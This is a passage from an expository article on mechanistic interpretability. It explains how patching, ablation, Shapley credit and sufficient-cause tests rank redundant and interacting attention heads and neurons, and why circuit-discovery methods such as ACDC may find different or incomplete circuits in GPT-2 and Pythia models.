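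| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 3.0 | Detects the repeated name | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but noising it removes only about a ninth of that amount, so by that measure it ranks twelfth. Noising head 9.6, which has the second-largest pure effect, slightly improves the answer, so noising ranks it 142nd, among the heads that harm the task.

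Noising also underrates the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Ranking by the pure effect fails in a different way, by missing heads whose effect depends on other heads. Nine heads detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but the pure effect ranks only one of them that high, head 5.5 at 19th. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the heads it works with still have corrupted inputs.

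A researcher who used only one method would therefore miss mainly redundant heads or mainly heads that need partners, depending on the method. Running both takes little extra work, and subtracting one result from the other gives the interaction. However, these results are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the pure effect varies across prompts by more than its average size.

### When the interaction disappears

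The two rankings do not always disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared them on several tasks, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
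| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They prove that the interaction cannot exceed the product of the change in the part, the change in its bypass and the maximum curvature of the later computation. Both changes are small when the prompts are nearly the same. If the later computation only adds the two changes, the interaction is zero.

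Choosing similar prompts does not always avoid the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the prompts only by swapping the two names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which had ranked second with unrelated names. The swap leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so patching cannot reveal heads that detect the repetition.

Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, but in 99 of the 129 programs in one collection, the interaction was effectively zero everywhere. A method could do well on those 99 and still misrank heads in a trained model.

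### Which heads stand in for which?

The single-part interaction compares a head with everything around it, so a negative value cannot identify the head's substitute. For that, researchers need the interaction between the removals of two parts, calculated from four runs as before. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the cross-interaction. Its sign is the reverse of the single-part term's:

| Relation | Single-part interaction | Cross-interaction |
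|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | −1 | +1 |
| Both are needed (AND) | +1 | −1 |

The single-part term follows the epidemiologists' sign convention, and the cross-interaction follows the one for removals.

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, barely act as backups for the name movers. Their cross-interactions with the three name movers are −0.015, +0.017 and +0.009, so each has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Their single-part interactions are negative, which suggests redundancy, so something else in the clean run must reduce their effect.

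Other heads do respond when the name movers are removed. The effect of head 10.2 grows from +0.05 to +0.31, and head 11.2 changes from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). These two account for about four-fifths of the eight backups' combined cross-interaction with the name movers, although Wang and colleagues had described neither as behaving like a name mover. The total is only a rough guide because it leaves out interactions among the backups. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads together raise their output when the name movers are removed, and these results suggest that most of this increase comes from a few of them.

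Cross-interactions also reveal parts that depend on each other. When each of the nine heads that track the repeated name is paired with each of the four that steer attention away from it, all 36 pairs have negative cross-interactions, as the two inputs to an AND do.

In a second task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both, a combination nobody had tested before, lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that the two MLPs partly compensate for each other.

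The credit due to a group can change sign depending on which other parts are intact, so no fixed score can describe its effect in both cases. Removing the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed. As a result, removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less (3.68) than removing only the 26 in the circuit (4.75).

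### Sharing out the interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing any set of parts equals the sum of the separate effects plus one cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. Shapley values split each of these interactions equally among the members of its group. In the running example, A has no effect when removed alone, so all of its credit comes from interactions:

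| Groups that include A | Cross-interaction of each | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| {A, D} and {A, E} | +1 | 1/2 + 1/2 |
| {A, D, E} | −1 | −1/3 |
| {A, B, C, D} and {A, B, C, E} | −1 | −1/4 − 1/4 |
| All five parts | +1 | +1/5 |
| Total | | 11/30 |

The number of groups doubles with every additional part, so researchers often stop at pairs. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to score the 704 heads of TinyLlama on 500 school mathematics problems, and finds the most important heads in layers 8 to 16. Stopping at pairs can badly distort the shares. In the running example, it would give A a score of 1, D and E 1/2 each, and B and C nothing, because removing B and C matters only in groups of three or more. When redundancy involves more than two parts, the pairwise approximation misses it, as single removal does.

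### Two opposite meanings of "redundant"

Some recent papers call two parts "redundant" when removing both does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests all 15 pairs among six attention heads of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles. It calls the first-layer heads 0.1 and 0.2 the most strongly redundant pair. Removing both lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while their separate effects added up to 2.244.

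By the removal rule, the two heads look nothing like a part and its backup. If their separate effects add up to 2.244, at least one is 1.122 or more, so removing both heads did less damage than removing that head alone. Once it was gone, the other head made the answer worse. Neither head can replace the other, though they may well write similar information, as the paper suggests.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) follows the same convention, which treats redundancy as overlapping damage. In the medical language model AlphaMed-8B, removing selected attention heads and MLP neurons together did 24% less damage than the sum of the two separate effects, which the paper describes as redundancy between them. But damage also overlaps completely in an AND, where both parts are needed and removing either one does all the damage. A reader who takes "redundant" to mean that one part can replace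 the other would draw the wrong conclusion in that case.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one signed number per pair cannot distinguish all the ways that parts combine. Their proof uses three inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs does not help predict the output without the third. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair. Others are +1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly suggests that the inputs interact in pairs.

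They instead measure what a part adds in every possible context and record three quantities:

unique = smallest gain in any context

redundant = gain when the part is alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain when the part is alone

For two parts that are each enough, this gives a redundancy of 1, as it should. In the running example, however, no part has any effect alone, so all five get a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1. These scores correctly show that each part needs a partner, but not that the pairs can replace one another. Aghilar and colleagues also define scores for pairs of parts, based on the most extreme interaction in any context, and these do show that replacement is possible. With only B and E present, adding either A or D is enough for "Rome", so A and D count as redundant. But the number of contexts to test doubles with each additional part. For the indirect-object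 task, Aghilar and colleagues tested every combination of ten heads.

### Testing whether two parts act together

Credit scores do not show whether two parts belong to the same sufficient cause. Epidemiologists have a test for this. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, derived statistical tests from the sufficient-cause model. If p₁₁ is the risk of disease with both exposures, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the risks with only the first or only the second, then some sufficient cause must include both exposures whenever:

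p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0

Suppose that nobody needs both exposures to fall ill. Then everyone who would fall ill with both would also fall ill with at least one of them alone, so p₁₁ cannot exceed p₁₀ + p₀₁. If it does, some people must need both. In the invented figures for smoking and drinking, p₁₁ exceeds the sum by 12 − 4 − 3 = 5, so some people must need both, provided that nothing else differs between the groups.

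The test does not assume monotonicity, meaning that an exposure never prevents the disease in anyone. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, show that if both exposures are monotonic, a weaker condition is enough:

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ > 0

Here p₀₀ is the risk with neither exposure. This is the interaction contrast again, but it can be misleading in networks, where parts often oppose the answer. Suppose the model answers "Rome" unless a second part is active without the first. The contrast is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, even though "Rome" never needs both parts. The stricter test gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so it correctly detects no need for both parts.

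In a network, the researcher can test a single prompt directly by checking whether the answer appears with both parts and disappears when either one is missing. The other parts can be active or ablated, as long as they stay the same. In the running example, A and B fail while everything else is active, because 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With C, D and E ablated, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so A and B must occur together in some sufficient cause. A and D never pass, whatever the state of the other three, so the test can distinguish A's partner B from its rival D.

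*Biologic Interaction and Their Identification* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2006) notes that its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them proves little. For example, the earlier even mix of AND and OR prompts fails because it gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, although half of the prompts would pass individually.

The test extends to larger groups. For three factors, VanderWeele and Richardson take the risk when all three are present and subtract the three risks when one is missing. On a single prompt, with the other parts held in one state, a researcher needs four runs to check this.

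Summing over every partial combination is less reliable. La Torre and D'Urso extend an index of Rothman's in this way in *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* (2026), dividing the extra risk from all the factors together by the total extra risk from every smaller combination. With two factors, an index above 1 means the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. With three, each factor appears in three of the smaller combinations, once alone and twice in pairs, so the index is 1/3 when the effects add up. Their result of 0.756 for alcohol, smoking and high cholesterol in an eye disease is therefore not evidence against synergy, though they interpret it that way.

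Passing the test does not establish a distinct mechanism. In the earlier threshold example, where any two of three parts are enough, two of them pass when the third is ablated, even though their effects on the score are additive. The result also depends on which parts the researcher has listed. VanderWeele and Richardson give an example in which two factors together cause a third, and the third alone determines the outcome. The first two pass the test only when the third is left off the list, because the third is a complete sufficient cause by itself. Similarly, two heads that jointly activate one neuron could pass when the researcher tests only heads, but fail once the neuron is included.

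## Is there one sufficient set of parts for a behaviour, or many?

How much credit a part deserves depends on how many sets of parts can produce the same behaviour without it. Nobody has a complete list of those sets for a large network, but several research groups have counted them by testing every combination of a few chosen parts, or of all the parts in a very small network. They found that one network can contain several sufficient sets, and that networks trained in the same way can each contain a different one.

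Differences between networks cannot explain why removing a part from one network leaves its behaviour unchanged. Suppose ten patients have each completed a single causal pie, and all ten pies differ. Removing any one slice from a patient's pie would still have kept that patient well. Ben, the drinker who completed two pies at once, would have fallen ill anyway if only one of his pies had lost a slice.

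### What counts as sufficient

The three studies with the most thorough counts use two different tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) deleted everything outside a chosen set of parts and ran what was left. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the whole network running and replaced the outputs of a chosen set of attention heads with their outputs on another prompt. The second experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* did the same with neurons.

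| Study | Chosen set | Rest of the network | The set suffices if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Neurons and connections, unchanged | Deleted | What remains is right on every input |
| *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* | Neurons with values from a related question | Running | The model prefers the related question's answer |
| He and colleagues | Heads with outputs from a second prompt | Running | The model prefers the second prompt's answer on over 90% of prompt pairs |

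These tests can give different results on the same network, because copying activations finds the slices missing from a pie, while deleting the rest of the network finds whole pies. In the running example, the model answers "Rome" if (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E). Suppose that only D is active on the Louvre prompt. Copying in E's value from the Colosseum prompt then produces "Rome", so E is sufficient by itself while the rest of the network is running. If a researcher deletes everything except E, the model no longer answers "Rome", and the smallest set that works is a pair.

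### Several sets within one network

The neuron experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The right answer is "Scar", and the intermediate answer is "Simba". For each question that a model could answer, the experimenter chose 12 MLP neurons and overwrote their activations with their values on "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This usually made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". Overwriting 12 random neurons in the same way never changed the answer.

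The experimenter then patched all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons:

| Model | Questions where patching all 12 changes the answer | Size of the smallest subset that does | Questions with two such subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

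These subsets suffice to change an answer, but they may not suffice to produce the original one. Some of the effect also comes from disruption. When the experimenter patched in values from an unrelated two-step question, the right answer typically lost 85% to 92% of its lead over the intermediate answer. The experimenter identified the separate subsets from the logits alone and did not check what the model would write after each patch.

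A single sum can produce two sufficient subsets with no neuron in common, even though they look like two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons, when patched, lowers the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" by 1. If the lead is 3.5, patching any four reverses it, and the 12 divide into three separate groups of four. If the lead is 6.5 and the neurons do exactly the same thing, it takes seven, and any two groups of seven share at least two neurons.

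The measurements mostly fit this account. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the subsets' effects with an R² between 0.84 and 0.90. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than the study's threshold. Separate subsets were also more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The experimenter chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs testing on new questions.

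The neurons' effects seem to add up until they overcome the lead, but with a little redundancy that simple addition does not explain. If the effects only added up, two separate subsets that each overcame the lead would have a joint effect of more than twice the lead. On the seven questions that all three models could answer, the median effect of patching all 12 neurons in Gemma was 1.80 times the lead, yet five of the seven questions had separate subsets. At least two questions must therefore have had separate subsets and a total effect of at most 1.80 times the lead. On those questions, unless the leftover neurons pushed the other way, patching both subsets together did less than the sum of patching each alone. The subsets may partly duplicate each other, although the rescaling of the residual stream could also shrink their joint effect.

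Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to test completely, so they didn't have to choose a group of neurons. One network computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and contains 85 different circuits that each compute the function perfectly when run alone.

The figure of 85 overstates the number of sufficient causes, because a working circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. In the running example, 17 of the 32 possible combinations of active parts produce "Rome", but only three are minimal.

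Méloux and colleagues also report much larger numbers, but these are counts of explanations. An explanation is a circuit together with a choice of logic gate for each of its neurons. The 85 circuits allow 45,543 explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Much of that growth could come from the choice of gates.

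Small networks with a single task may also have more alternatives than language models, which use their parts for far more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each gate they added, up to four gates. But their larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network.

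Deleting connections gives a similar result in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that are enough for the model to identify the indirect object when every other connection is set to zero. With a penalty for reusing connections, the search found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. The model gets every prompt right with either set alone.

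Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. But the two sets are not independent the way Suzy's and Billy's rocks are. Removing the first set leaves 93% of the second in place, yet the network then picks the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The second set may depend on some of the 96 shared connections, or connections outside both sets may interfere with it.

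The search also rewarded sets whose removal ends the behaviour. By the removal rule, such a set must contain a part of every other sufficient set, so any two sets that fully met this goal would share at least one part.

Chen and colleagues also explain their result by a sum and a threshold. If each connection adds something to the score, a large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones will have nearly the same total. Small differences between the totals do not matter as long as the right answer scores well above the alternatives.

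Different circuits can also be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models copying repeated text, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

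Finally, one network may use different parts on different prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects using almost entirely separate circuits for two groups of sentence templates. Counting across both groups would give two sufficient sets. But on any given prompt only one set might be complete, and removing a part of that set would change the answer.

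### Different sets in networks trained alike

He and colleagues compared networks on indirect object identification, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. The correct answer is the name that is not repeated, so repeating "Mary" instead of "John" changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". They copied the outputs of chosen attention heads at the final token from one run to the other and checked whether the network's answer changed to match the run they copied from.

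They studied GPT-2 small, as OpenAI released it, and five models of the same design that other researchers had trained with one recipe and different random seeds. In each model they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs of heads. The percentages show how often the answer followed:

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest sufficient set |
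|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

In each of the five seed models, exactly one pair of heads suffices. This counts against there being many sufficient sets, at least among sets of two. There could still be sufficient sets of three or more heads without that pair. The result also depends on the 90% threshold. For seeds 49 and 343, the best pair clears it by less than one percentage point, so a slightly higher threshold would leave no sufficient pair and a slightly lower one might admit others. In the other three models, the best pair is more than five points ahead of every other pair.

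Part of the result follows from the test itself, which makes it unlikely that two sufficient sets of heads have none in common. If two such sets existed, we could give the first its outputs from the "John" prompt and the second its outputs from the "Mary" prompt. When the rest of the network is running the "Mary" prompt, only the first set differs from it, so the answer must be "John". When the rest is running the "John" prompt, only the second set differs, so the answer must be "Mary". Switching the rest of the network to the "John" prompt would therefore have to change the answer from "John" to "Mary", which is implausible for most prompts. This argument doesn't rule out overlapping pairs, such as {A, B} and {A, C}, so excluding those is what the count adds.

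For a similar reason, the size of the smallest set does not show whether its heads are complementary or redundant. Two heads may both have to change because each supplies something the other lacks, or because both carry the same name, so that changing only one leaves the other supporting the original answer. Ablating one head could help to distinguish these cases, because it should end the behaviour only if the heads are complementary.

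A network can have a unique smallest set and still have redundancy elsewhere. The three heads in GPT-2 small's set all belong to the group that steers later heads away from the repeated name, and none is a name mover. When these three heads change, the name movers and their backups can all respond, so the test does not show that the backups can replace the name movers.

Training may have produced much the same arrangement all five times, even though the five pairs look different. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 8.7 in one seed model need not correspond to head 8.7 in another. But the order of layers is meaningful, and every pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10.

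He and colleagues found more variation among ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in random seed. All ten models identify the indirect object with 91% to 99% accuracy:

| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

In one run, copying in a new value for a single head switches the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another run the most effective head does so on only 23.6%. In the first run, changing one head overrides everything the other heads contribute to the original answer, so no equally strong alternative can be active at the same time. A backup that is normally inactive could still exist, because copying in a new value does not test what happens when the head is missing.

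The five-head set is the smallest that a search found. No pair suffices in that run, but a set of three or four heads might. The number of heads needed also varies between tasks. For choosing "he" or "she", the ten runs needed two to four heads, and for continuing a repeated sequence, the search found no sufficient set smaller than twelve.

The size of the smallest sufficient set can change even when the network changes only slightly. In the GPT-2 model with seed 21, the best pair's success rate at five successive late checkpoints was 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the smallest set goes from two heads to three and back to two, although the pair never became much better or worse. Other changes are large. During one Pythia run, the behaviour shifted from depending on one head to depending on several, and the best single head's success rate fell from 93% to 29%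 while the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

A large difference in the number of heads does not establish that two models use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare algorithms without first describing them. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its known circuit, then check whether a variant's internal representations resemble those of the model it came from more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if this comparison cannot distinguish the two models and 0 if it always can.

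On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This held across models of very different sizes, even though larger models tend to use more parts. Comparing the ten Pythia runs in the same way would help show whether the runs with one head and those with three compute the answer differently.

### One witness or every smaller set

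The statement "the smallest sufficient set has three heads" means that some set of three heads suffices and that no smaller set does. A single example proves the first claim, but the second requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair. Removing one head at a time from the three would not be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a three-part circuit that fails if any one part is missing but works when two particular parts are both missing.

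Neither claim can be checked on every possible prompt, so He and colleagues worked out how many interventions it takes to establish each one with at most a 5% chance of error. For a single set that succeeds on a share μ of prompts, with a threshold of τ and an allowed error of α, the average number is at least:

ln(1/α) ÷ [μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))]

With a threshold of 90%, this gives about 106 interventions for the best pair in the seed 21 model, where μ is 0.963, and about 19,000 for GPT-2 small's set of three, where μ is 0.9053. The actual tests needed more, with medians of 528 and 93,916 interventions, because they also had to find the successful set among 106 and 470 candidates respectively. The number of interventions depends mainly on how far μ is from the threshold, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the number.

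Testing many sets also makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of scoring every candidate on the same prompts and accepting any that exceeds the threshold. With 100 prompts, the practice 38% of the time accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it still did so 16% of the time.

To rule out smaller sets, the experimenters have to test every pair of heads. Most pairs never change the answer and can be dismissed quickly. A pair that succeeded on at least 90% of prompts would fail on two prompts in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to dismiss a pair. Testing more pairs does not require stricter evidence for each, because if some pair does suffice, the experimenters would wrongly conclude that none does only if they dismissed that particular pair.

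He and colleagues carried out both kinds of test on instruction-tuned models. The table shows three cases in which the two claims together establish that the smallest sufficient set has exactly three heads:

| Model and task | Interventions to show that some three heads suffice | To rule out every single head | To rule out every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, capital cities | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
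| SmolLM2-360M, indirect object | 216 | 960 | 233,210 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, capital cities | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

Across all the models and tasks, they tested 223 claims that some set of a given size suffices, and certified 220 of them, using about 335,000 interventions. The search for promising sets took another 8 million interventions. They established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

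The number of sets to rule out rises steeply with their size. In the Pythia run where the search found a set of five heads, proving that five is the minimum would require ruling out 487,344 sets of three and about 17.2 million sets of four.

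## What has a circuit-discovery method found?

Testing every combination of parts is feasible only for small groups, so researchers usually run a circuit-discovery method instead. The method searches for a subset of parts and connections that carries out a behaviour, and researchers report the result as "the circuit". In Rothman's terms, this subset could be one sufficient cause, the union of several, or a set that lacks some needed parts or includes extra ones.

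### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for their circuit for indirect object identification. They write F for the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside a given set:

faithfulness: |F(circuit) − F(model)| is small

completeness: |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit

minimality: for each part v of the circuit, |F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)| is large for some K

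A complete circuit therefore behaves like the full model whichever of the circuit's parts a researcher removes from both.

In the running example, the model answers "Rome" if (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E). A faithful circuit must contain at least one of these sufficient causes, and {A, B} is enough. But {A, B} isn't complete, because removing K = {A} stops the circuit from answering "Rome", while the full model still gives that answer through {D, E}.

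The removal rule implies that a circuit is complete if and only if it contains every sufficient cause. If a circuit lacks some part of a sufficient cause S, removing all the circuit's parts that are not in S leaves an incomplete piece of S, so the behaviour ends. Removing the same parts from the model leaves all of S, so the behaviour continues. If the circuit contains every sufficient cause, removing any set of its parts disables the same causes in the circuit and the model. Like the removal rule, this assumes that no part works against the behaviour.

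"Minimal" is more ambiguous. Wang and colleagues require only that each part matters after some other removal, which means that it belongs to at least one sufficient cause in the circuit. A stricter definition requires that no smaller part of the circuit would do:

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Every part matters after some removal | No smaller subset is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
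| {A, B, C} | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| {A, B, C, D, E} | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All five and an idle part | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A "minimal circuit" can therefore be either a single sufficient cause or the union of all of them. The two are the same only if there is just one sufficient cause. The phrase "the circuit" suggests that there is only one.

Completeness is hard to test because most choices of the subset K may not show that anything is missing from the circuit. For example, the circuit {A, B, D, E} lacks only C, and only 3 of its 16 subsets show that it is incomplete: {B, D}, {B, E} and {B, D, E}.

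Wang and colleagues had a similar experience with GPT-2 small. Their 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a gap of only 0.1, so the faithfulness results were no reason to include the backups. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The 26-head circuit passed these tests, but when they chose the set of removed heads one head at a time to make the completeness gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The two circuits did about equally badly in this search.

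A large gap can occur even when a circuit doesn't lack a sufficient cause, because the completeness test ignores the sign of the difference and heads outside the circuit can also oppose the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such opposition after removing the whole circuit.

### Greedy pruning on an OR

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a method, usually called ACDC, that starts at the output and works backwards, overwriting one connection at a time with a corrupted value. If this changes the output by more than a chosen threshold, the method restores the connection and keeps it in the circuit. Otherwise, the connection stays overwritten for the rest of the search.

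Suppose either of two connections can switch on a neuron. Overwriting one of them leaves the neuron on, so the method discards that connection. Overwriting the other then switches the neuron off, so the method keeps it. If the method had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the connection it discarded.

The same thing happens to whole sufficient causes in the running example:

| Order of testing | What the search does | Circuit |
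|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Discards A, B and C, then needs D and E | {D, E} |
| D, E, B, A, C | Discards D, E and B, then needs A and C | {A, C} |
| D, E, C, A, B | Discards D, E and C, then needs A and B | {A, B} |

Of the 120 possible pruning orders, 48 give {D, E}, 36 give {A, B} and 36 give {A, C}. Every order gives a circuit that is faithful and has no unnecessary parts, but is incomplete. Two researchers who prune the same network in different orders could find circuits with no part in common, and both would be right that their circuit is sufficient.

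ACDC also applies its threshold to each step separately, so it can discard many small contributions and end with an unfaithful circuit.

### Noising and denoising

When researchers patch one part at a time, noising finds the inputs of an AND but misses those of an OR, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend choosing between the two methods based on the expected structure. In the running example, an OR of several ANDs, neither method finds any of the five parts when they are patched one at a time.

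A greedy search does find something, because it keeps its earlier changes. In greedy denoising, the researcher starts with all five parts corrupted and restores them one at a time, undoing a restoration only if it brings "Rome" back. If the researcher works in alphabetical order, restoring A has no effect, so A stays clean. Restoring B or C would now complete a sufficient cause, so both stay corrupted. Restoring D has no effect, so D stays clean, but restoring E would then bring "Rome" back, so E stays corrupted.

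The result is {B, C, E}, one of the four cut sets. If no part works against the behaviour, greedy noising always returns a sufficient cause and greedy denoising always returns a cut set.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine noising and denoising to recover more of a circuit. They describe a circuit as a collection of gates, each with several connections into one receiving part. Besides AND and OR gates, they include ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so each connection into it has a visible effect.

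They run a circuit-discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, then label each connection by where it appears:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

The labels depend on how many connections each run keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled as AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size.

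Greedy methods create another difficulty. By the paper's own analysis, greedy noising finds one connection of an OR gate, and greedy denoising finds all of them. Both runs find that one connection, so it would be labelled ADDER instead of OR. The same happens to one connection of each AND gate. Methods that estimate effects from gradients give cleaner labels, because they find none of an OR gate's connections by noising and none of an AND gate's by denoising.

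Chen and colleagues tested three circuit-discovery methods on GPT-2 small: ACDC, a gradient method and a method that learns which connections to keep. They ran each on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by combining noising and denoising damaged performance noticeably more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for the gradient method. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone and more faithful than those found by denoising alone.

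The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On the indirect-object task, with 1,000 connections and 30 random seeds, two ACDC circuits found by noising alone disagreed on about 22 more connections, on average, than two found by the combined approach. For the method that learns which connections to keep, the difference was about 90. This fits the idea that noising keeps an arbitrary branch of each OR.

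The proportions of the gates depend heavily on the method, so they do not show how common each gate is in GPT-2. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, the gradient method found far fewer OR connections, and the learned method found mostly ADDER connections. However, ADDER gates contributed most to the output under all three methods, which agrees with Mueller's expectation that effects more often add together.

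The gates also seemed to have different roles. An OR gate's connections mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

Chen and colleagues test completeness differently from Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit from the model and checking that performance collapses. Any set that contains a cut set passes this test, so {A, D} would pass even though it contains no sufficient cause.

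Combining the two searches can still leave components out of the circuit. If both test the components in alphabetical order, greedy noising gives {D, E} and greedy denoising gives {B, C, E}. Their union, {B, C, D, E}, is faithful, and removing it ends the behaviour, but it omits A, which belongs to two of the three sufficient causes. Chen and colleagues derive their guarantees for separate gates that feed the output directly, whereas in this example an OR combines several ANDs.

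### Four grades of minimality

A greedy search can also stop too early if parts interfere with one another. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts compute the following values:

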